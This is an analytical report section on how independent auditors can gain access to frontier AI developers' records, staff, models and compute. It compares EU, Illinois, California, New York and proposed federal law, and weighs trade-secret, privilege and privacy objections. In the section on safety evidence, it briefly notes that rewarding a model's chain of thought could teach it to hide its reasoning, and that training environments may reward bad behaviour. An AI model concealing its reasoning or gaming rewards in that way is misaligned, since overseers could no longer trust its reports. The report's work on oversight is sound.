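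A levy or pooled fund seems the most promising way to pay for computing power, because the fund could buy runs from the developer at cost and the auditor would owe the developer nothing. Until such a fund exists, the auditor and the developer can use their contract to reduce the risk to the auditor's independence. Before testing begins, they can calculate how many runs they need to test the claims and add a reserve for surprises. The developer would provide credits for all of those runs, keep them separate from any credits for general research, and have no right to withdraw them after a bad result. The auditor would publish the amount of credits it received.

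## Legal rights of access

A promise of credits, records, interviews or models helps an auditor only if the company keeps it or somebody can compel the company to. An auditor's access may rest on the company's permission, a contract or law, and the difference matters most when the company refuses. Suppose the auditor of the invented developer asks for the cluster log, which would show when the model was first used, and the company says no.

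An auditor who has only the company's permission cannot compel it to hand over a log. If the company refuses, the auditor can withdraw or finish the report without it. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face break-in on these terms. Goyal and colleagues record that the three investigators were limited to seven questions set in advance and could not query the main model involved. GovAI adds that they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Breaking this public promise would be embarrassing, but the promise is still a form of permission that Anthropic could withdraw unilaterally.

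If a contract entitles the auditor to a log and the company refuses to hand it over, the company is in breach and the auditor can sue. But a court would usually award money for the auditor's own loss, which might be little more than an unpaid fee, and courts seldom order a company to cooperate with an audit it no longer wants. The people most at risk from a hidden safety failure are not parties to the contract and normally cannot enforce it. The most valuable terms are therefore those that work without a court, such as full payment if the company ends the audit early and a right to publish that it refused a request.

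The contract should also name the usage log. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations quoted by Charnock and colleagues, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", which would not clearly cover such a log.

When the law grants a right of access, the state can punish a company that refuses it. But the right often belongs to a regulator, and a law can require a company to hire an auditor without giving the auditor any means of enforcement. An auditor who is refused access has to persuade a public official to act.

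### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and requires those with the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could probably obtain the cluster log this way, but it would have to explain how the log relates to a duty in the Act, since breaking a company promise does not in itself infringe the Act.

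Under Article 92, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can also evaluate the model to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Its request for access must state the legal basis, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing.

The Commission settled the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It may request access to source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. Its requests may extend to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set a minimum throughput, which would prevent rate limits from leaving evaluators with too few runs. On paper, this is the deepest access to models in any of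 the laws discussed here.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the provider from learning the tests but removes the provider's own record of how outsiders used its model. The regulation allows logging to be switched off only to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation, and the Commission and the provider may well disagree about what is necessary.

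The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider, among other things, whether they had a contract with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically bar experts who had such a contract, but the criterion could be awkward to apply because the organisations with the most experience of testing unreleased models gained it under agreements with developers.

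Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete the data once they no longer need it. The experts have similar duties and must maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

These powers are weaker over staff, since neither article provides for compulsory interviews or office visits. Before requesting model access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards, but the provider can presumably choose who attends. The Commission could therefore examine the weights of the invented developer's model more easily than it could question the officer who signed.

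A private auditor cannot use either article. If the hypothetical developer refuses to give its own auditor the log, the auditor can at most alert the Commission, and only if the confidentiality agreement allows it.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice provides for private evaluators. A developer that signs it agrees to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its most advanced models, in addition to its own tests. Exceptions include models similar in safety to one already assessed, and cases where the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

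The code requires outside testing, but its terms on "appropriate" access and adequate resources leave the evaluator's access largely undefined. Because the code is about testing models, it also gives evaluators no obvious claim to approval emails or usage logs.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. A signatory that gives its evaluator too little access breaches the code, but the code gives the evaluator no remedy. The Commission could still ask how the company is meeting its legal duty to assess systemic risk, and fine it if the answer is inadequate.

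### Illinois: a required audit with partly undefined access

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. From January 2028, any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act.

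Section 10 requires the developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the audit covers the company's own commitments. The framework must also describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively for internal work. The invented sign-off rule would be part of that description. Because the requirement says "extensively", a company could argue that it doesn't apply when three researchers try out a checkpoint. That argument should fail if the company's published framework applies to all internal use, as the invented one does.

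Illinois requires an audit, and Section 10(d) of the Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for it, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The Act doesn't define "materials" or mention staff, models or computing power. It also doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary when the auditor and the company disagree.

The cluster log is clearly a "material". A model checkpoint might be one, since it is a file, but the right to receive a file does not obviously include the computing power to run it 3,000 times. Interviews are the hardest to count as "materials". An auditor could argue that the Act requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out, and that nobody could assess this from documents alone. The Act also requires the audit to follow generally accepted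 auditing standards, which normally involve questioning staff. These are good arguments, but no court will have considered them before the first audits begin. Until a court does, an auditor should write access to staff, models and compute into the contract.

Under the Act, making a model available to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. The company can therefore give the auditor a checkpoint of an unreleased model without first publishing the report that the Act requires at deployment, so the reporting requirement is a weak excuse for withholding the model.

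To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read materials on its premises. The Act does not require these restrictions to be reasonable, so some could defeat the audit without formally denying access. For example, to check that staff loaded the model the officer approved, an auditor may need to compare 64-character hashes, which is impractical without notes. If the auditor's working papers reach the state authorities, the Act exempts them from public records requests, which removes one reason for the developer to withhold information.

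### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes their approach as assessment and disclosure, to which Illinois adds independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in either law.

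Neither law therefore gives an auditor a right of access, and refusing access does not by itself break either one. SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework. A developer that promises an outside assessment in its framework and then blocks it may violate SB 53, but the promise would have to be specific, such as "we will give the assessor the usage logs".

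The attorneys general who enforce these laws can investigate suspected violations and may obtain records that an auditor could not. But they need a reason to investigate, and a compliance audit is one of the few ways to discover an unreported breach.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill (H.R. 9925), would fill several of the gaps in the Illinois law. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

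The bill copies much of the Illinois audit provision but widens the access clause. Auditors would get "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information they reasonably need. Of the added terms, "personnel" would cover the officer who signed, "systems" would probably cover the model and its safeguards, and "timely" would help an auditor who receives the cluster log the day before the report is due. The clause still does not mention computing power, although an auditor could argue that access to a system means little without the capacity to run it.

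This yearly audit would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. This organization would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

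The licensed body would have stronger rights than the compliance auditor in two respects. Any security restrictions the company placed on it would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting secrets, while the compliance auditor would face the same open-ended restrictions as in Illinois. The licensed body would also have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. There is no good reason for these differences, since compliance auditors depend even more on internal records and readers of their reports equally need to know what the auditors could not see.

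### What a refusal costs

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who gets access | To what | Confidentiality terms | Maximum penalty for refusing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission and its experts | Documents, information and models, down to the weights | Legal duty on officials and experts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
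| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | Outside evaluators | "Appropriate" model access and information | Mostly left to the contract | None in the code |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Developer may limit notes, copying and removal | No separate penalty; $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to have a proper audit |
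| California SB 53 | In force | No auditor | Nothing specified | None for auditors | None, unless the refusal breaks the developer's framework |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No auditor | Nothing specified | None for auditors | None specific to audits |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Bill in the House | An auditor the developer hires | Materials, records, personnel and systems | As in Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |
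| FRONTIER Act, licensed verification | Bill in the House | A licensed body the developer hires | The same, unredacted | Reasonable, narrowly tailored limits | $1 million per violation per day |

The Illinois Act does not list refusing the auditor access among the failures that can lead to a penalty. To seek a penalty for refusal, the state attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit that section 10(d) requires. That seems the better reading, because the same subsection gives the auditor the right to those materials. But only the attorney general can bring the case, so the auditor cannot sue under the Act to get the cluster log. The Act also does not mention a court order to hand over the material, only a penalty.

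The size of the fines also creates a poor incentive. In Illinois, breaking the framework and failing to have the audit each carry a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. A company that knows the log would reveal a breach may therefore face no larger fine for hiding the breach than for admitting it. It may also save the cost of a thorough audit, which could exceed the fine. Falsely claiming to have complied risks a further penalty, but a company can avoid that penalty by making no claim.

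For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company, at 3%, would be about $300 million. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for intentionally or negligently failing to provide information or model access, and for supplying incomplete or misleading information, such as a cluster log with a week missing. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a company can still use the procedure to gain time.

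Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a company that withheld the log for 30 days could face a fine of up to $30 million. The US attorney general could also seek an injunction, a court order to comply. An injunction would probably help an auditor who needs one particular file more than a fine would.

A federal law could eventually replace parts of the Illinois law. Illinois allows a developer to comply by following designated federal rules if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The FRONTIER Act's audit might qualify, but a federal law with no audit should not.

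### Banks, reactors and online platforms

Other industries settled many questions about access long ago. GovAI cites bank examination and nuclear inspection as precedents for assessments on a company's premises, but bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have much stronger powers than any private auditor of AI developers.

Examiners of US national banks may thoroughly examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. They do not have to show in advance that a document is reasonably necessary. If a bank's affiliate refuses to provide information or submit to examination, the bank can lose its charter, and with it the right to operate. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Personal liability will affect an officer's decision about whether to hand over a log differently than a fine on the company would.

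The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. The operator must give them rent-free office space and, once they have identified themselves and met the plant's security and safety requirements, immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The Commission can fine the operator or suspend its licence. This arrangement is the closest precedent for employee-level access at an AI developer, although a nuclear operator, unlike an AI developer, cannot end it because it dislikes a finding.

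Both regimes rely on a licence or charter that the state can take away. AI developers in the United States hold no comparable licence or charter. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the Act does not let officials cancel the statement if a developer obstructs an audit. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, though withholding a log would not in itself meet that test.

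Bank examiners and resident inspectors are also public officials, whom the company cannot choose or dismiss. Experts appointed by the European Commission are in a similar position, while the Illinois auditor is closer to the auditors of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. They choose the auditor, but the DSA is more explicit than Illinois about access. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer oral or written questions, and refrain from hampering or unduly influencing the audit. A platform that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The DSA also lets the Commission carry out its own inspections, a power not provided by Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act.

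DSA auditors who cannot examine part of a platform's compliance, or cannot reach an opinion on it, must explain why in their report. This keeps readers from mistaking a refusal for a clean result, although the evidence is still missing. The Illinois Act requires auditors to describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, but it doesn't expressly require them to list what the company withheld. Auditors could still include such a list in their description of methods. For the invented developer, it might read: "We asked for the cluster log on 3 June and again on 17 June. The company refused both requests, and we could not establish when staff first used the model."

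## The trade-secret objection and related legal fears

Goyal and colleagues write that companies resist deeper access because of trade secrets and privacy. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said Anthropic and OpenAI feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. These fears have some basis, but most are better reasons to control how auditors handle secrets than to keep auditors out.

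### What makes something a trade secret

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has a very similar test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

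Neither test requires total secrecy. A company's staff, suppliers and lawyers must know some of its secrets, and a contract requiring them to keep those secrets counts as one of the reasonable steps. If an auditor who signed such a contract gives a secret to a rival, the company can sue the auditor, and also the rival if it knew of the breach. But the US Supreme Court wrote in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing a secret to someone with no duty of confidence extinguishes the owner's right. A developer should therefore have the auditor sign a confidentiality contract before sharing any files, but a confidential audit would not forfeit its trade secrets.

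At a frontier developer, all of the following could qualify:

| Secret | What a rival could gain | How it might leak | How an auditor could see less of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Months of failed experiments avoided | A sentence or two that someone remembers | Only one or two auditors learn it |
| Reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with scoring rules) | Ready-made training material | Copied files | Read a random sample on the company's machines |
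| Architecture | A cheaper or faster design | A remembered diagram, or output probabilities | Skip it, since few commitments depend on it |
| Data mixture (the shares of code, books and so on) | A better recipe | A short list of percentages | Ask which topics the data covers, not the shares |
| Raw reasoning text | Examples for training an imitation | Transcripts copied in bulk | Read selected transcripts without exporting them |

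The date of an approval is almost useless to a rival, but the cluster log may also show how many chips each job used and for how long. An expert could use those figures to estimate the size of an unannounced training run. The auditor mainly needs the time, the account and the model's hash, so the company could leave out the chip counts and replace project names with codes. But a code could conceal an early load, so the auditor should be able to have any job decoded.

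Developers often want to protect more than trade-secret law covers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work at OpenAI for six weeks. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category would include a missed sign-off, which is embarrassing but can't help a rival build a better model.

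### The developers' strongest case

The argument against deep access runs roughly like this:

1. The information is very valuable.
2. Auditors would see much of it, some by accident.
3. Nobody can undo a leak.
4. Auditors may also work for rivals.
5. Safeguards do not reduce the risk enough.
6. Developers should therefore refuse auditors deep access.

Some of the information is very valuable. Hurel and colleagues write that evaluators may need to see some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the technology sector. If a rival spends $6 billion a year on development, a method that saves it a month of work is worth about $500 million. But that value falls as other companies discover the method themselves, and auditors can check many commitments without learning anything so valuable.

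*Auditors would see much of a developer's confidential information, some of it by accident.* GovAI acknowledges this for assessments inside a developer's offices. Evaluators may overhear conversations or notice systems outside the scope of their work, and staff may tell them things that they would not put in writing. Evaluators can also pick up tacit knowledge, such as how engineers approach a security problem, which filtering documents can't prevent. A compliance auditor who needs three sets of records and a few interviews would learn much less than a team with months of open-ended access, which is another reason to tie each permission to a claim the auditor is checking.

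A court can order someone to stop using a leaked secret and award damages, but it can't make a rival's engineers forget it. A small nonprofit auditor also could not pay for a $500 million loss. The law deters the people involved more than it compensates the victim. In the United States, deliberate theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison. A rival that accepts the secret also risks a lawsuit. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, shares worth about $245 million to settle a lawsuit over files that an engineer had allegedly taken from Waymo.

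*Auditors may also work for rivals.* Few organisations are qualified for this work, so the best usually deal with several developers. METR, for example, studied four for a single report. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which a former auditor may not work for the audited company or its competitors.

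Other advisers already accept such limits. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic barred the bankers working on its stock-market listing from OpenAI work for six months. The same rule would be expensive for a small evaluator. Someone who spends four months at one developer and then waits six before starting at the next is available for this work only 40% of the time, so an organisation that wants six people always on site would need 15. Longer assignments at the same developer would reduce the waiting, though evaluators might then grow too close to the company. Any ban should at least be limited to individuals, because banning whole organisations would quickly leave developers with nobody to hire.

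GovAI cites a US rule that bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The rule removes an examiner's incentive to go easy on a future employer, but it is a weak precedent for protecting secrets because it does not stop the examiner from joining a rival bank.

Secrets could also reach a rival through the evaluator's business. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. The rule is meant to protect independence, but it would also stop an evaluator from selling advice to a competitor of the company it audits. A rival might even buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the assessors it engaged in November 2026,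 for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Access agreements should therefore cover what happens to the evaluator's notes and staff if another company buys the evaluator.

Another objection is that safeguards do not reduce the risk enough. Supervised rooms and company computers can prevent copying, but they can't stop people from remembering what they saw. Some safeguards also damage the audit. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, which could make frank interviews difficult. The remaining risk should be judged against the comparable risks that developers already accept from employees, opponents in court and customers.

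Employees know more secrets than any auditor and often leave for competitors. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids most contracts that would stop them. GovAI suggests that evaluators under strict cooling-off rules could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees. Suppose 2,000 employees know a secret and 100 of them join rivals each year. If all six members of an audit team also joined rivals, the total would rise only to 106. The comparison is less reassuring for a secret that only 20 people know. Employees also often have a financial reason to protect secrets, because they own shares that lose value if a secret gets out.

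California's rule also complicates the remedy, because it may void a clause that bars an individual auditor from joining a rival. The developer and the audit organisation could instead agree on which clients the organisation's current staff may serve, because California courts generally judge restrictions between businesses more leniently.

Companies also show secrets to direct opponents when a court requires it. GovAI notes that in patent cases in northern California, the other side reviews source code on secured computers without taking copies, and every inspection is logged. The court's model order includes an optional clause that bars people who saw the secrets from working on patent applications in the same field until two years after the case. The clause restricts one use of what they remember but leaves them free to do other work.

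Developers that refuse deep access still can't keep everything secret. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the weights of the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. Goyal and colleagues cite other research in which people used interfaces to extract training data or to train imitations of a model. Some deeper access, such as access to training code, would reveal more than queries do. But giving an auditor the same interface that customers use adds very little risk, because customers can already send the same queries and don't have an auditor's duty of confidence.

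The premises of the trade-secret objection support strict limits on auditors' access to a few secrets, mainly training methods that someone could remember and repeat. They don't support withholding approvals, incident files or test results, and they leave out the value of finding a broken safeguard.

### When the secret is the safety evidence

The information an auditor needs to judge a model's risk can include what developers consider crucial intellectual property. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions.

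Suppose the invented developer also promises never to reward a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, since such rewards could teach it to hide its reasoning. The best evidence of whether the developer keeps this promise is the scoring code in its reinforcement-learning environments, but that code could also help a rival train a better model.

The company can show the auditor its code without making it public, since the auditor can publish a verdict with no technical detail. If even that seems too risky, the auditor could read a random sample of the environments, as GovAI suggests for finding those that reward bad behaviour. This would probably reveal a common violation but could easily miss a rare one. The company promised that there would be no violations, so even one matters, but if only one of 2,000 environments breaks the promise, a sample of 100 has a 5% chance of including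 it.

A better test would be a program that searches all 2,000 scoring files for any use of the chain of thought. It could run on the company's machines and return only a list of suspect files. The sealed environment that Isaac and colleagues piloted might also let the auditor keep the search terms private. The auditor would still need to read some files, including a few the program did not flag, to check that the program works.

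Neither approach suits a single training technique, because there is nothing to sample and a search may reveal little. The company could explain the technique to two auditors from different organisations, who would accept a longer cooling-off period and tell their colleagues only whether the claim holds. Readers would have to trust two people, which is better than trusting the company alone.

If the company still refuses, the auditor should report the claim as unverified. A developer can't reasonably present a method as proof of safety and also refuse to show it to anyone outside the company. It can offer other evidence or withdraw the claim. Transluce's agreement is a partial remedy, because the complete findings go to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on evidence that the public never sees, but its members still belong to the organisation being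 assessed.

### Audit reports in court

One legal fear unrelated to rivals is that people suing the developer will obtain the audit report, as happened to the American bank Capital One with a report on a March 2019 data breach. The breach exposed the data of 106 million applicants. The bank hired outside lawyers, who engaged the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* (2020) observes that the bank appeared to follow standard practice. On 26 May 2020, a magistrate judge nevertheless ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs. The district court upheld the order on 25 June, according to the National Law Review.

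Capital One had relied on work-product protection, which lets a party withhold documents it or its advisers prepared because of litigation. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* explains that the bank had to show that Mandiant would not have written substantially the same report "but for" the lawsuits, and could not. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the court noted that Mandiant's existing contract already called for such a report, and that the bank had sent it to many non-legal employees, external auditors and regulators. The law blog Byte Back (2020) contrasts this with a breach at the credit bureau Experian, where Mandiant's report stayed protected. Experian had not given the full report to its incident response team.

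GovAI cites the Capital One case to warn that courts can obtain information from audits. A compliance audit is even more exposed, because its purpose is to check compliance and the auditor would write much the same report even if nobody ever sued. The company could try restricting who reads the report, as Experian did, but its engineers would then have trouble fixing what the auditor found.

The additional risk is smaller than it first appears, because someone who sues the invented developer can demand the approval email and the cluster log whether or not an audit took place. The audit report saves them the work of comparing the two and adds an expert's opinion. This can hurt a company that broke its promise, but protecting such a company is a poor reason to avoid an audit.

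The available remedies limit who sees the report. GovAI proposes that evaluators notify the developer of any legal demand, unless the law forbids it, and seek a protective order, which is a court order that restricts access to a document. Auditors can also put technical secrets in a separate annex, so that a court can order disclosure of the findings without the annex. They should not promise to destroy their notes when a lawsuit looks likely, because destroying them then may be illegal.

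### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In the United States, a company that voluntarily shows such advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege, and opponents in later lawsuits may be able to obtain the advice. Work-product protection is harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not waived it by showing documents to its financial auditor, which was neither an opponent nor likely to pass them to one. It is less settled whether sharing documents with regulators waives protection. Byte Back notes that the Capital One court did not decide whether sharing a report with four regulators was a waiver, but thought the argument "may have some merit".

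In most compliance audits, the company can avoid the problem by sharing facts and withholding advice. When the officer signed is not privileged, even if the officer mentioned it to a lawyer. The company should list each document it withholds, with its date, author and general subject, so that the auditor can see whether staff copied a lawyer into ordinary emails to keep them secret. If the company's defence is that its lawyers approved the early use of the model, the auditor needs to see their advice or treat the defence as unproven.

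A statute could remove more of the risk. US banks may give privileged documents to their federal supervisors without waiving privilege against anyone else. That rule does not cover private auditors, so a similar rule for AI audits would have to include them.

### Personal data

Chatbot conversations may include medical questions, names and confidential work. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal basis to share them with an auditor and may share only what the audit requires. A legal duty to share data is a valid basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so the Illinois audit requirement would not justify sharing European users' chats. The developer would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests and weigh them against the users' rights.

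An auditor can check the sign-off without user conversations but needs information about staff, such as login times and messages. The GDPR protects that information too, if it applies to the developer's handling of it. The company can replace most names with codes and identify only the officer and the people the auditor needs to interview.

A safeguard that monitors public traffic is harder to audit without personal data. The auditor could use invented conversations for most tests and read a small random sample of real ones to check whether the invented ones were realistic. GovAI points to trusted research environments, in which researchers analyse sensitive health data on a controlled system and staff screen the material before it leaves. Automatically removing personal details can destroy evidence, such as an account name showing that one person made 50 attempts. Replacing each account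 name with its own consistent code would preserve that pattern.

### Volunteering when rivals do not

GovAI warns that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational harm while protecting those that refuse. Suppose two companies used a model before the sign-off. The one that hired an auditor may face bad press and a lawsuit, while the other looks better only because nobody audited it. JD Supra also sees conflicting incentives in the Capital One ruling, because the court counted it against the bank that it had hired Mandiant before any breach.

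GovAI mentions the option of an exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw before publication, as companies could in METR's pilot. This would attract more volunteers, but if four of ten audited companies have broken their frameworks and withdraw, the public will see six clean reports. A right to reply is a better protection, because the company can correct errors and describe its repairs while readers still learn about the breach.

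The most complete remedy is to require audits of every large developer, as Illinois will from 2028. Until then, several developers could agree to publish their reports on the same day, and business customers could ask developers without an audit why they don't have one. Regulators can also reward disclosure. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine when a company discovers a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and fixes it. A state attorney general could show similar leniency to a developer that volunteered for an audit and reported the early load its auditor had found.

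## Secure rooms, company laptops, vetting and clearances

A developer can let an auditor study scoring code, logs or even model weights without handing over a copy. The auditor works on site, and the company controls the room, the computer and what leaves the building. In February 2023, Meta instead sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. Hurel and colleagues recount that the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Researchers working only on Meta's own machines would have had no file to upload.

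GovAI argues that on-site work can allow deeper access as well as better security. Remote evaluators usually need a login that works over the internet, and a stolen login can stay valid for months. If the login works only inside the company's building, the company has less reason to refuse access to the systems behind it.

### Safeguards on the developer's premises

| Safeguard | Leak it prevents | Cost to the auditor | How to reduce the cost |
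|---|---|---|---|
| On-site room | Files copied to outside computers; intruders using a remote connection | Travel, fixed hours, less help from colleagues | Long opening hours and a private phone line |
| Company-managed laptop | Files leaving on a personal device | Familiar tools may be missing, and the company can read drafts | Install the tools beforehand; write conclusions elsewhere |
| Least-privilege account, which opens only what the task requires | Sight of unrelated secrets; a stolen login that opens everything | A wait for each new file; no way to request a file the auditor has never heard of | Show the auditor an index of all files |
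| Activity log | Unnoticed copying or browsing | The company can see which suspicion the auditor is pursuing | Keep the log away from the people under audit |
| Escort | Photographs; visits to other projects | Staff speak less freely | The escort waits outside during interviews |
| Screening of notes | Secrets leaving in writing | Delay, and a screener may remove an awkward fact | Set a deadline and keep the originals |
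| Cooling-off period | Remembered secrets reaching a rival | Fewer people will take the job | Apply it only to those who saw valuable secrets |

Most of these safeguards also give the company some power over the auditor. Suppose the auditor searches for the invented developer's checkpoint on Monday and plans to interview the officer on Wednesday. A manager who reads the activity log would have two days to help the officer prepare. To prevent this, the company's security team could withhold the log from managers until the audit ends, unless the team finds signs of copying.

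Screening the auditor's notes can take a lot of time. If the auditor submits five batches and must wait two days for each before continuing, a 20-day audit loses half its time. The auditor and developer could agree beforehand that dates, job titles and model hashes need no screening, since they are of little use to a rival. For other notes, GovAI mentions escrow, in which a third party holds them. This keeps secrets from leaving with the auditor, and if the third party holds the unscreened originals, the auditor can later prove what a screener removed.

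### Matching safeguards to risks

Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers and evaluation organisations, to judge which kinds of access create which dangers. They rate a risk as high when the access is a main route to the harm and an attack would be much harder without it. These are their ratings for four kinds of access that an auditor might want:

| Access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Access that outlasts the job |
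|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading weights and activations | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Test data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

An auditor checking the sign-off needs test results and the cluster log. The highest-rated risk for test results is accidental exposure, which a ban on copying and a check of the auditor's notes would mostly prevent. A long cooling-off period would add little. The cluster log is part of the computing infrastructure, where the greater danger is a stolen or forgotten login. The company could avoid that danger by exporting the log to a separate machine, so the auditor never needs an account on the cluster. The auditor should watch the export, since the company could otherwise leave out a week of entries.

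Hurel and colleagues cite a case from August 2025 to show the danger of stolen logins. Attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce, and used the tokens to take large volumes of data. Recommended precautions include hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They count six types of access in the summary but eight in the table of ratings.

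They make the developer responsible for every technical control and both sides responsible for most of the procedural and contractual ones. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. This is reasonable for an auditor that stores files at its own office, but a small nonprofit that works only on the developer's laptops should not need its own security department.

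### Rules from other inspections

Patent litigation offers a useful way to limit what escorts may do. Under the model order for patent cases in northern California, reviewers read source code in a secured room on a computer with no internet connection. The owner of the code may watch them, but only to make sure they don't copy or record it. Reviewers can request paper copies of limited portions they need for court filings or expert reports. Auditors of AI developers need a similar right to copies, because a finding is hard to defend later without an extract from the record.

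When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give the inspectors secured offices, with individual workstations in a lockable room, and read-only access to the relevant systems. Read-only access suits an audit of logs because nobody can later accuse the auditor of changing an entry. The lock helps keep the inspectors' papers from the bank's staff.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In routine inspections they visit agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. State representatives may accompany them if this does not delay or impede their work. For the invented developer, the strategic points might be the test records, the approval system and the cluster log. But inspections limited to a fixed list can miss undeclared activity. Before 1991, routine inspections missed a secret nuclear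 weapons programme that Iraq ran alongside its declared activities. An auditor therefore also needs a way to ask for systems that are not on the list.

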